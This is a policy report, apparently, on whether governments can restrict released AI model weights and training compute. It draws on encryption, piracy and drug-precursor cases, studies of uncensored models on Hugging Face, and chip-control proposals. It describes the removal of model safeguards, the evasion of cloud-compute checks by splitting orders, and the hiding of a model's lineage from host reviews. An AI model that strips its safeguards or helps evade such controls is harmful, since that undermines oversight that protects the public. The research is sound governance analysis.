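Zimmermann, an American programmer and anti-nuclear campaigner, wrote the encryption program PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy") and released it for free in June 1991. A Senate bill had alarmed him by urging communications companies to give the government access to the plain text of messages. The program soon spread abroad, although US law treated strong encryption as a munition that required an export licence. Federal investigators examined Zimmermann's role for three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book, because the government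 had a much weaker legal basis for restricting the export of books. Volunteers outside the United States later scanned a printed edition and rebuilt the software from it. PGP remained available throughout, and the government relaxed most of its controls on encryption by 2000.

Elbakyan, a programmer from Kazakhstan, founded Sci-Hub in 2011 to give people free access to research papers that publishers charge for. The publisher Elsevier sued her in New York and won $15 million in 2017, and the American Chemical Society won another $4.8 million later that year. She lived beyond the reach of American courts and did not pay. Publishers had more success against her web addresses. Registrars cancelled many of them, but she moved the site to new ones. Daniel Himmelstein and colleagues estimated that in March 2017 Sci-Hub held 69% of all scholarly articles, and 85% of those behind paywalls.

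A lawsuit in India affected her more than either American judgment. Publishers sued in the Delhi High Court in December 2020, and Elbakyan promised through her lawyer not to upload new papers while the case continued. She hoped to win because Indian copyright law has broad exceptions for education and research. Sci-Hub largely stopped adding papers, apart from some large batches that she defended as consistent with the promise. In August 2025 the court ordered Indian providers to block the site after finding that she had broken her undertaking. The prospect of winning in court had still restrained her for a time, which a $15 million judgment had failed to do. The tens of millions of papers already on the site stayed there throughout.

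Wilson, a law student in Texas, published the design files for a plastic pistol in May 2013 to show that governments could no longer control guns. Anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make most of its parts. People downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days before the State Department told him to take them down because he might have exported weapons data without a licence. He complied, but copies were already on The Pirate Bay and other sites, where they remained. He later sued the government, and a 2018 settlement would have let him publish the files, but a federal judge in Seattle blocked it at the request of several states. Wilson responded by selling the files to Americans by post. The government never prosecuted him for publishing them, though federal rules now require a licence to post ready-to-print gun files online.

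The authorities knew who all three publishers were and still could not recover the published material. The cases are weaker evidence that punishment fails to deter idealists, because none of the three went to prison for publishing, and Wilson obeyed the order he received. The cases are also famous because the publishers went ahead. Someone who wrote a similar program in 1991 but decided not to release it after reading the export rules would not appear in any history of encryption.

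### Tornado Cash and code that runs by itself

Zimmermann could have stopped working on PGP, but the developers of Tornado Cash built a service that would keep running without them. Tornado Cash hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users pay coins into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address, so an observer can't easily connect the two payments. The service runs on programs stored on the Ethereum network, and in 2020 the developers gave up their power to change or stop the main ones.

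The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022, which made it illegal for Americans to use the service. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. GitHub quickly took down the source code and suspended the developers' accounts, and Circle, which issues a digital dollar, froze coins at the sanctioned addresses. Use of the service dropped sharply. But the programs kept running for anyone who could reach them directly, and Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, soon put the source code back on GitHub for teaching and research.

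In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The law allowed it to block foreign "property", and the court held that programs which nobody can own, control or alter are not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

Prosecutors have done better against the developers. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to five years and four months for money laundering in May 2024, then released him under electronic monitoring in February 2025 while he prepared his appeal. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiring to launder money and conspiring to violate sanctions, so prosecutors could retry him on both. A third developer, Roman Semenov, faced the same charges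 but remained at large. Two weeks after Storm's conviction, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime.

The prosecutions may discourage other developers from building such services, especially those who hope to profit, as this group did. But the prosecutions couldn't shut down the existing service. Published model weights would also remain available after a prosecution, although someone has to supply a computer and electricity each time a model runs. Governments can therefore restrict the use of weights through the companies that rent out computers, much as they could restrict the use of Tornado Cash through GitHub and Circle.

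### Cutting off a drug ingredient

None of these crackdowns tried to stop people from making the forbidden thing. Governments have long tried to do this with drugs. Methamphetamine producers need ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients of cold medicines. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) explains that making these chemicals takes a complex, large-scale industrial process. Illegal laboratories have to get them from a legitimate manufacturer's supply, so a government can try to control the few places where they are made and sold in bulk.

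In mid-1995 the US government shut down two suppliers that had provided more than half of the ingredients for the country's methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, traced what happened before and after the shutdown. Their evidence came from California, according to The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*.

| Measure | Change after the closure | Recovery |
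|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell by 35% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell, by 55%, though Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. The effects were much larger than those of any file-sharing crackdown and did not depend on changing users' minds about the law, but they were brief because producers found other sources.

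Dobkin and colleagues warn against generalizing from this case. The 1995 shortage was among the largest and most abrupt in any rich country in decades, and a study of one event over time can't separate the policy's fading effect from other changes in the drug market. They studied a more typical measure, the limits that 35 US states placed on sales of cold medicine between 2004 and 2006. Because the states acted at different times, the researchers could compare states that had limits with states that did not yet have them. The number of methamphetamine laboratories fell by 36%, with the largest fall among small ones. Consumption did not measurably change, probably because Mexican producers made up the difference.

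Producers had also adapted to earlier federal laws by switching to whatever remained unregulated. After Congress controlled the bulk powder in 1988, producers turned to tablets. When later laws restricted tablets, they exploited an exemption for medicines in blister packs. In the long run, foreign production more than replaced the supply that the controls had removed. *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* cites US government figures showing that the price of a pure gram fell 57% between 2007 and 2015, while average purity rose from 56% to 92%.

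A broader review by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (2025), is somewhat more encouraging. It covers 26 studies of 37 measures and rates 14 of the measures effective, with effects that lasted from a few months to seven years. Measures failed when they covered chemicals that producers weren't using, affected only small operations, or left producers free to switch suppliers or routes. Five of the ten measures aimed at wholesalers worked, compared with seven of the 25 aimed at shops. Both closures of companies that had been diverting chemicals also worked. The samples are small, but controls seem to work best close to the source, where there are few sellers to watch.

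The review's estimates of the longest effects deserve some caution. After a 1988 US law controlled several chemicals, heroin prices rose by 93% and supply seemed to stay low for two to five years. That estimate comes from James Cunningham's research group, which critics say sometimes assumed when a law would take effect and neglected other explanations for sudden changes in drug markets.

The recent fall in US fentanyl deaths may turn out to be the most important case. Deaths from fentanyl and similar drugs peaked at 76,000 in 2023 and fell by more than a third by the end of 2024. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (2026) uses government data and Reddit discussions to argue that a major shortage was partly responsible. Bloomberg's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the researchers thought tighter Chinese controls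 on ingredients were the likely cause of the shortage. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* criticizes the argument, citing China's 2017 restriction on carfentanil, a related drug. Deaths dipped slightly in 2018 but began to climb again the next year.

### What carries over to model weights

Model weights can be copied as easily as songs and research papers. A large model takes up far more space than a song, which makes public hosting sites more useful to ordinary downloaders, but people have shared large film collections for twenty years without relying on any one company. The file-sharing record is therefore a good guide to what happens after a release. Pressure on hosting sites can make a model harder to find and reduce casual use, especially if it reaches many sites at once, but it is unlikely to stop someone determined to get the model. Sites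 have taken down AI models too, as the next section describes.

Training a powerful model resembles drug production more closely, since it requires large amounts of a physical input that only a few companies can make. The precursor studies suggest that a government can cause a shortage of such an input, and that producers will immediately look for substitutes. But drug makers use up their ingredients, so a shortage hurts them as soon as their stocks run out. AI chips work for years, and existing ones would stay in use after the supply of new ones was cut off, so the effect would appear more slowly.

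A temporary shortage also has different effects for drugs and AI models. In 1995, each month of scarcity meant fewer people in hospital, and the drug's return didn't undo that benefit. A group that waits four months for chips releases its model four months late, but the model is then permanently available, so the delay is valuable only if people use it to prepare.

Drug and copyright policies have the easier aim of reducing average use. Halving hospital admissions was a major achievement, and the studios profited when a small share of pirates started paying. Some harms from AI models, such as fraud or fake sexual images, also grow with the number of users, and just making a model inconvenient to obtain could reduce them considerably. Fewer downloads offer much less protection if the danger is that one capable group will use a model to build a biological weapon, because that group would be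 among the most willing to search for a copy.

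## Finding out whether grassroots groups train models or mainly pass them on

The drug and copyright cases suggest that a government can sometimes create a shortage of a physical input but can rarely recall a file. The lesson that applies to grassroots AI groups depends on whether they train models or mainly pass them on.

### Four roles and what each depends on

| Role | What it requires | What could restrict it |
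|---|---|---|
| Training a model from scratch | Large amounts of compute, data and engineering skill | Limits on chips and rented computers |
| Modifying an existing model | Published weights and modest compute | Limits on upstream releases, or safeguards that resist removal |
| Repackaging a model | Published weights and somewhere to upload the result | Limits on upstream releases, or action by hosts |
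| Hosting models | Storage, bandwidth and usually a company to pay for them | Legal duties and penalties for the host |

Some people play several roles. A volunteer might modify a model, compress it and upload both versions. Hosts are easier to threaten than repackagers, who may be known only by an account name.

### Counting modified models and their copies

The most detailed count comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs. It covers "uncensored" language models, which someone has altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. 10a Labs searched for them in repositories (collections of files, each with its own page) that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026.

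They searched the site's model and dataset listings for 55 keywords, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything 15 prolific producers had published. This gave 17,727 candidates. They then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort these into categories and reject false positives, which removed 30% and left 12,360 repositories.

| Category | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
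| Compressed copies of uncensored models | 8,164 |
| Merges of several models | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |

Each original had 2.4 compressed copies on average, but some producers' originals had far more. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one account's 192 originals, or more than nine per original. The remaining originals averaged about two.

Most accounts that release uncensored models either make them or copy them, but don't do both. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 accounts that produced originals and at least 1,011 that redistributed them, and 24% of the producers did both. Production is widely spread, with 61% of producers publishing only one model. Copying is more concentrated, and three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. The largest, mradermacher, made 36% through a partly automated process and takes requests from the public. Triangle104 made 11%. The third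 account made 4% and describes itself as part of mradermacher's team, so the 52% may come from only two operations.

The number of producers is also growing. After a free tool automated the removal of safeguards in November 2025, new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338, and the number of accounts that had ever produced one grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. A government that tried to deter producers one by one would have to pursue a growing number of them, most of whom publish once and stop.

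### How far to trust the counts

A keyword search won't find models whose names and descriptions don't indicate that safeguards are missing or, probably, their copies, so the true totals could be considerably higher. The study also leaves out private repositories, direct downloads and other hosting sites such as ModelScope.

10a Labs did not check GPT-5's labels against human judgements, so nobody knows how often they were wrong. The mistakes probably matter more for judging what someone intends to do with a model than for telling a compressed copy from an original, since the file format usually shows whether a model is compressed.

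The study also counts repositories instead of distinct sets of weights. Two accounts that compress the same model in the same way add two to the total, but a single repository that offers a dozen levels of compression adds only one. The figure of 2.4 therefore measures how often people repackage models, not how many people download the results.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used a different method in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* and found a broadly similar share of compressed versions, which gives some reassurance about the proportions. They started from about 1,200 known uncensored models and followed the recorded links between models and training datasets to find others, since a model with an uncensored parent, for instance, is probably uncensored itself. They identified 11,598 such models on Hugging Face and tested a random sample of 84, all of which were uncensored. Compressed versions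 made up 74.5% of the total, compared with 67% of the models in the 10a Labs count.

Lin and colleagues also looked at how people made the rest. Of the 562 models whose training method was described in enough detail, developers made 523 by adjusting a small part of an existing model's weights, 27 by adjusting all of them, and only 12 by training from scratch.

Their definition is broader in one respect, because it includes models that never had safeguards. The most downloaded model on their list is Mistral 7B, with about 20 million downloads. The French company Mistral published it without safeguards, so volunteers didn't have to remove any.

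The two studies disagree more about what people build with these models. 10a Labs searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. GPT-5 classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were built for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that exploits the lack of safeguards, and the rest as ambiguous. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, followed by cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs at 16% each.

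Two security professionals reviewed a smaller set of 229 GitHub applications for Lin and colleagues, and judged that most had benign purposes and that 14, or 6%, existed to provide malicious services. All 14 offered "not safe for work" role-play or storytelling, and one imitated Hitler. The difference between 25% and 6% probably reflects the definitions and samples as much as any change over time. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their own networks, want many of the same answers as criminals, so a program's description may not reveal whether a tester or a criminal wrote it.

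### Who gets the credit for a download

Upload counts are a poor guide to influence, because many repositories attract almost no users. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, measured downloads instead. Several of them work at Hugging Face, which gave them access to its internal records covering June 2020 to August 2025. They analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. They counted each user at most once a day per model and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads.

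In a sample of the most popular models, companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in 2022 and earlier to 37% in 2025, while that of individual users with no stated affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. Each download is counted under the account that uploaded the file, even if someone else trained the model, so these figures don't establish that power has shifted from companies to the grassroots.

Repackagers benefit greatly from that rule. Among models that appeared between August 2024 and August 2025, the most downloaded account was lmstudio-community, which converts other developers' models for the desktop program LM Studio. It had 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Alibaba's Qwen. Together with two similar accounts, comfy and mlx-community, it accounted for more than 22%. Longpre and colleagues call these organizations a new layer of intermediaries between the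 companies that train models and the people who use them. Demand for their work has grown as models have become larger. Quantized models rose from 1% of downloads in 2023 to 12% in 2025.

The alternative is to credit each download to the developer of the base model, from which the downloaded version derives. Suppose 60 people download a model from the company that trained it and 100 download a volunteer's compressed copy. The company gets 60 of the 160 downloads if uploaders are credited, and all 160 if the base model's developer is. The volunteer's share falls from 63% to zero, although 100 people may have needed the compressed copy to run the model.

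Even when downloads of modified models are credited to the base models' developers, and only models less than a year old are counted, developers outside the top 20 still increased their share from 20% to more than half. Not all of them are grassroots groups, since small companies and universities also fall outside the top 20, and the data cover image, speech and classification models as well as chatbots. Some modified models are also still credited to the people who modified them, because the records of which model was built from which are incomplete. Even so, the rise suggests that companies' models do not explain all of the grassroots groups' popularity.

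### How model families grow

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses recorded links between parent and child models to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One tree starts with an IBM Granite model that had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct descendants, 13 were quantized copies and five were fine-tuned versions. Only two of the 18 had descendants of their own, and both were fine-tuned.

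That pattern is typical. People who want to modify a model generally start from an uncompressed version, so quantized copies seldom lead to further models. In many large families, most models descend directly from a single source, although a few chains extend to nearly 40 generations. Redistributors therefore make a model easier to use but do less than modifiers to create new ones.

The trees also show how little control the original developer keeps. About 15% of child models had a different licence from their parent, mostly a more permissive one. Models under Google's Gemma licence most often led to models under the Apache or MIT licences. The Gemma licence restricts certain uses and requires anyone passing the model on to include the terms, while Apache and MIT have no such provisions. Some of these changes may have breached the original licence. A child model's documentation is also about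 half as long as its parent's, so later users learn less about what they are running.

Laufer and colleagues could use only the links to parent models that uploaders had recorded. An uploader who wanted to hide a model's origins could leave out the parent's name, so the resulting family trees describe open collaboration better than concealment.

### Whose models the grassroots modify

In the 10a Labs data, 57% of the uncensored models and copies descend from Western base models and 38% from Chinese ones. Of the Western group whose base model is known, 52% descend from Meta's Llama, 17% from Google's Gemma and 15% from Mistral's models. Alibaba's Qwen accounts for 80% of the Chinese group, and DeepSeek's models often appear as a secondary source. Multiplying these shares suggests that Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba supplied the base models for nearly four-fifths of the total.

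Chinese models were the source of 1% of new repositories in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has since stayed near half. 10a Labs attributes the rise to availability, since producers tend to use whatever capable model is popular and free. If so, restricting releases by American companies alone would mostly send producers to Chinese models.

This is the strongest evidence that grassroots groups depend on upstream releases, but it comes from language models with their safeguards removed. People who remove safeguards have little reason to train a model themselves.

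### Volunteers who trained their own models

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to build an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3. In June 2021 it released GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, which it had trained on processors that Google provided free to researchers. In February 2022 it released a larger model, which it had trained on chips from the cloud company CoreWeave.

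BigScience, which Hugging Face coordinated, was larger still, with more than 1,000 researchers. In July 2022 it released BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion weights, slightly more than GPT-3, which had appeared two years earlier. The French state provided time on a public supercomputer. BigScience also wrote a licence that forbade a list of harmful uses, so its members thought openness was compatible with some restrictions.

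These projects show that volunteers can train a significant model, but they depended on donors whom a government could easily identify. Google, CoreWeave and the French state could each have refused, and none was likely to help train a model it considered dangerous. Decentralized training could reduce this dependence, as the section on the duration of compute limits explains.

The gap in computing power has widened too. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation used in training as six times the number of weights in the model times the number of text fragments in its training data. This gives about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP for GPT-J and 3.9 × 10²³ for BLOOM. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, which is roughly 100 times as much as BLOOM and 2,500 times as much as GPT-J.

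A volunteer group's model doesn't have to match the leading companies' models to cause harm. According to Lin and colleagues, criminals reportedly used GPT-J to run WormGPT and EscapeGPT, two services that sellers promoted on underground forums. GPT-J was then two years old and weak by commercial standards, but it was free and had no safeguards to remove.

### Modifications that change what a model will do

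Calling grassroots groups redistributors also understates what modifiers do. Lin and colleagues gave harmful requests to uncensored models and to the models they were made from. Training or fine-tuning had raised the share of requests answered from 21% to 78%. Compressing already uncensored models made little difference, changing the share from 72% to 68%. The researchers counted a request as answered if the response contained none of 227 common refusal phrases, so these figures don't show whether the answers would have helped a criminal.

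One of the first public disputes over such a modification involved GPT-J. In 2022 the AI researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned it on millions of posts from a section of the message board 4chan known for hateful content. He named the result GPT-4chan, let it post there without telling other users, and made it available on Hugging Face, which first restricted access to the model and then disabled downloads. Kilcher's fine-tuning had produced a model that wrote differently from EleutherAI's original GPT-J and unmodified copies of it.

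The effects can be far more serious. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) state that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Limits on chips would do little to prevent this, because the modifications need so little compute.

Most modifications still build on abilities that the original developer supplied. Removing a model's refusals doesn't improve its chemistry or programming. Further training on specialist data can add knowledge, but a small group is unlikely to turn a weak model into one that rivals the best. For dangers that require advanced scientific or hacking skill, the evidence supports the view that grassroots groups matter mainly because they unlock and spread companies' models. The support is much weaker for sexual images and abusive text, which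 require only a modest model and some well-chosen training data.

Companies also pay for modifications. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model from the developer of Dolphin, a popular family of uncensored models. Redistributors then published 73 repackaged versions of it on Hugging Face. A threat of fines could deter a company like Venice.ai from commissioning another model, but it wouldn't remove the 73 versions already published.

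### The LLaMA leak of 2023

Grassroots redistributors can also spread a model that its developer never meant to publish. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights to researchers who applied, under a licence that barred commercial use. Each successful applicant received a complete copy, so Meta relied on all of them to keep it private.

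The arrangement lasted a week, until someone posted a link on 4chan to a torrent of the weights on Friday 3 March. CyberScoop reported that somebody also submitted a request on Meta's GitHub page to add the torrent link there. Another request, submitted the next day, was to add links to copies on Hugging Face.

Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that it still believed its approach balanced responsibility and openness. On 6 March it asked Hugging Face to take down the copies on its site, and Hugging Face did. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* adds that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, cautioned users against uploading the weights.

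Two weeks later, on 20 March, a contractor acting for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about a repository called llama-dl. The contractor said that most of the copies other users had made of it infringed to the same extent. GitHub therefore disabled the whole network of 403 repositories within about a day, and published the notice on 21 March.

But llama-dl held a short program that downloaded the weights from another site, not the weights themselves, so disabling it removed a convenient way to get the files without removing the files. Neither Hugging Face nor GitHub could do anything about the torrent, which depended on the people who already had copies.

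By then the model was also much easier to run. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published llama.cpp, free software that ran compressed versions of LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. Many redistributors now use a file format that came from that project.

Meta soon stopped restricting access. In July 2023 it published Llama 2 for anyone to download, with permission for most commercial uses. The takedown notices had restricted the casual spread of LLaMA for about four months, until a better model became lawfully available. The leak shows that a developer can't rely on vetting once it has given many people the whole file. It reveals little about the harm that a dangerous model would cause, because LLaMA was weak by current standards.

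### What hosts and registries can achieve now

Hugging Face had no public terms of service when it launched its model-sharing service, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* by Gorwa and Veale (2023). In May 2021 it published terms that reserved the right to remove content but included little about moderation. The company wrote more detailed rules after the GPT-4chan controversy.

Enforcement still relies heavily on complaints. Lin and colleagues found that Hugging Face acted against uncensored models only after users reported them. Only 16.5% of the uncensored models they identified carried the site's "not for all audiences" warning. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), which examined models for making sexual images of real people, also describes Hugging Face's enforcement as apparently reactive. Hugging Face explicitly prohibited models that depict identifiable people without their consent,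 but the image-model site Civitai did not at the time.

Copyright notices work faster than general complaints, but few developers of open models can use them. Meta could object to copies of LLaMA because it had not authorized them. A permissive licence allows people to modify and share a model, so a host that wants to remove a modified version has to rely on its own rules or on some other law.

A removal can also be temporary. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* explains that if a user contests a copyright complaint, the site restores the content after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner sues. But anonymous uploaders must identify themselves to contest a complaint, because US law requires them to give their name and address.

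Complete removal is hard even on one site. Suppose that a host has a 90% chance of finding each repository that contains a forbidden model, independently of the others. It would remove an original and two copies, three repositories in all, about 73% of the time. With nine copies, or ten repositories, that falls to about 35%. The most popular models have the most copies, so the host would fail most often with the models that people most want. If the chance of finding each repository were 99%, the host would remove all ten about 90% of the time.

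Lin and colleagues also found copies of 33% of their uncensored models on at least one of five other platforms, including 2,473 on OpenCSG and 1,670 on ModelScope. The descriptions on those sites showed that the models had come directly from Hugging Face, so removing a model from Hugging Face early could keep it off smaller sites that hadn't copied it yet. OpenCSG and another Chinese platform, WiseModel, promised improvements after the researchers reported their findings to them, which suggests that some hosts would cooperate.

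The Triangle104 account and its 936 compressed copies vanished from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. The company says the models persist as copies elsewhere, but it did not measure how many. Its claim is plausible, since the original models were in other people's accounts and anyone could compress them again. But Laufer and colleagues found that quantized copies rarely have descendants, so some of Triangle104's versions may have become hard to find. A follow-up count would show how quickly other redistributors replace a large account.

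Because the copies are concentrated in a few accounts, hosts could target those accounts, but closing the three largest would not make 52% of the models unavailable. Many of those models also have copies in smaller accounts, and mradermacher's request system shows that users will ask for missing ones. Closing large accounts could also do serious harm to legitimate users. The account responsible for 4% of the copies has converted more than 26,000 models, only 364 of them uncensored, and mlx-community's roughly 4,000 members convert models to run on Apple computers. Removing specific models would do less damage than banning the people who convert them.

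Hosts have a better chance of limiting how many people use a model. Ollama, a program for running models at home, has its own registry, from which users can install a model with one command. In the 10a Labs data, 43% of the applications built on uncensored models mention Ollama in their documentation, and 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. The Dolphin family powers 30% of the applications, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to its availability in Ollama's registry.

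The timing also suggests that convenience matters. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The climb began in mid-2025, as Ollama's registry matured and several months before the release of the tool that multiplied the supply of uncensored models. This is only a correlation, and developers were building more AI applications of every kind in 2025. If Ollama removed a model from its registry, a determined developer could load the file from somewhere else, but someone following a beginner's guide might settle for a model the registry still offered. Several hosts and registries acting together would probably achieve more than one, just as British courts achieved more by blocking many pirate sites at once.

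A host can delay a model only before people start downloading it. The largest families in the Laufer study grew slowly at first, then rapidly, and then levelled off, so a host that acts in the early phase has far fewer copies to find. It could hold new uploads for review if they descend from a model that has raised concern, although uploaders could avoid the check by hiding the parent's name. Holding every upload would delay hundreds of thousands of harmless ones.

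The early phase can be very short. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2, then withdrew it because they had forgotten to run a required safety test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that in the few hours the model was online, several people downloaded it and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face.

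## Restricting access to the computing power that training needs

The basic case for controlling compute instead of files is that nobody can copy a chip, whereas people copied WizardLM 2 within hours of its release. Most later proposals build on the version of this case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024), which names four properties that set compute apart from data, algorithms and finished models. Large-scale compute is detectable, because a big training run needs thousands of specialized chips in a building that draws a lot of power. It is excludable, because chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold. It is quantifiable, because engineers can count chips and operations. Finally, only a few companies can make the chips, so a government has few suppliers to watch.

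The supply chain is still about as narrow as it was in 2024. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory AI chips need, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the most advanced chip-printing machines. The chips are harder to find once they leave the factory. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to an owner. Its search of public sources for large data centres located only 15% of the total.

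Total training FLOP has also become a weaker guide to what a model can do, because developers can improve a model in ways the total doesn't reflect. They can distil a stronger model's abilities into a new one with a modest training run, or have a finished model use more computation on each answer.

### Six measures, from the factory to the customer

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 control mechanisms by how close they are to working. The readiness column below follows those ratings.

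| Measure | Who has to cooperate | Readiness | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Chip companies, customs services, allied governments | In use | In force in the US since 2022; stricter bill pending |
| Chip registry | Manufacturers, resellers, owners | Near-term | Proposal |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Cloud companies, preferably in many countries | Near-term | US order revoked in 2025 |
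| Reporting thresholds | Developers and data-centre operators | In use | Law in the EU; US order revoked in 2025 |
| Location verification | Chip designers and owners | Near-term | US bill pending |
| Time-limited chip licences | Chip designers and the governments issuing licences | Needs research | Proposal |

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Exporters need a licence for chips above certain performance limits, and related rules cover chipmaking machines. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the US government still allows sales of Nvidia's H200 processor to China case by case. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of the next generation, Blackwell, for at least 18 months. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed,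 agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

Export controls restrict chip sales by country, so they don't stop a volunteer group in Texas or Berlin from buying chips. They affect grassroots releasers mainly through Chinese companies, whose models 10a Labs found were the basis for about half of new uncensored repositories. Those companies are short of compute. In Senate testimony, Feith (2026) cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Even so, the strongest open-weight models since 2025 have come from China, as Ferrari (2026) observes in *The best AI you can own is Chinese*.

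The shortage of computing power may even encourage Chinese companies to publish their models. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) argue that Beijing supports open weights partly because developers around the world then improve Chinese models, which offsets some of the lack of hardware. Chinese companies have other reasons to publish, including fame and the trust of foreign customers, so it is hard to say how many releases the controls have caused.

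A chip registry would record each advanced chip from fabrication to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Fewer than two dozen plants could make such chips in 2023, so it is fairly easy to record chips when they are made. Resellers and owners would then have to keep the record up to date. The burden on the public depends on which chips must be registered. A registry of data-centre chips would cover companies and universities, but adding gaming cards, which can also train small models, would extend it to millions of homes.

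A group that cannot buy chips can rent them, so some proposals would require cloud companies to verify the identity of large customers. A provider could also add up each customer's hours of chip time and raise a warning as the total approaches a legal limit. This is one of the less intrusive forms of monitoring because the provider would not need to look at the customer's data or code.

Customers can defeat the check by dividing their work among providers. If H100 chips run at half their top speed for 8-bit arithmetic, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or 390 chips for a month. One provider would probably notice such an order. If the order were split among ten providers, each would see a customer renting 39 chips, and they would have to pool their records to see the whole project. Pooling would create a shared database of who is computing what.

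President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, called for cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but had not finalized them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order would have done little about a domestic group in any case.

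The same order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and operators to report very large clusters. The EU's AI Act, which is in force, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses a systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. Ansari points out that these schemes rely on developers' own figures. Both training thresholds are also far above the compute used for any model volunteers have trained, as BigScience's BLOOM used about a twenty-sixth of the EU's threshold.

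Location verification is meant to catch smuggled chips. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so a chip in Beijing can't appear to be in Frankfurt unless someone extracts the secret key that identifies it. Ansari cites an estimate that a suitable network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

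The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require such checks for advanced chips sold abroad. Lawmakers have considered adding it and two other chip bills to the defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. But the company already promotes closer monitoring to customers. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that tracks chips' performance across data centres, as Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes.

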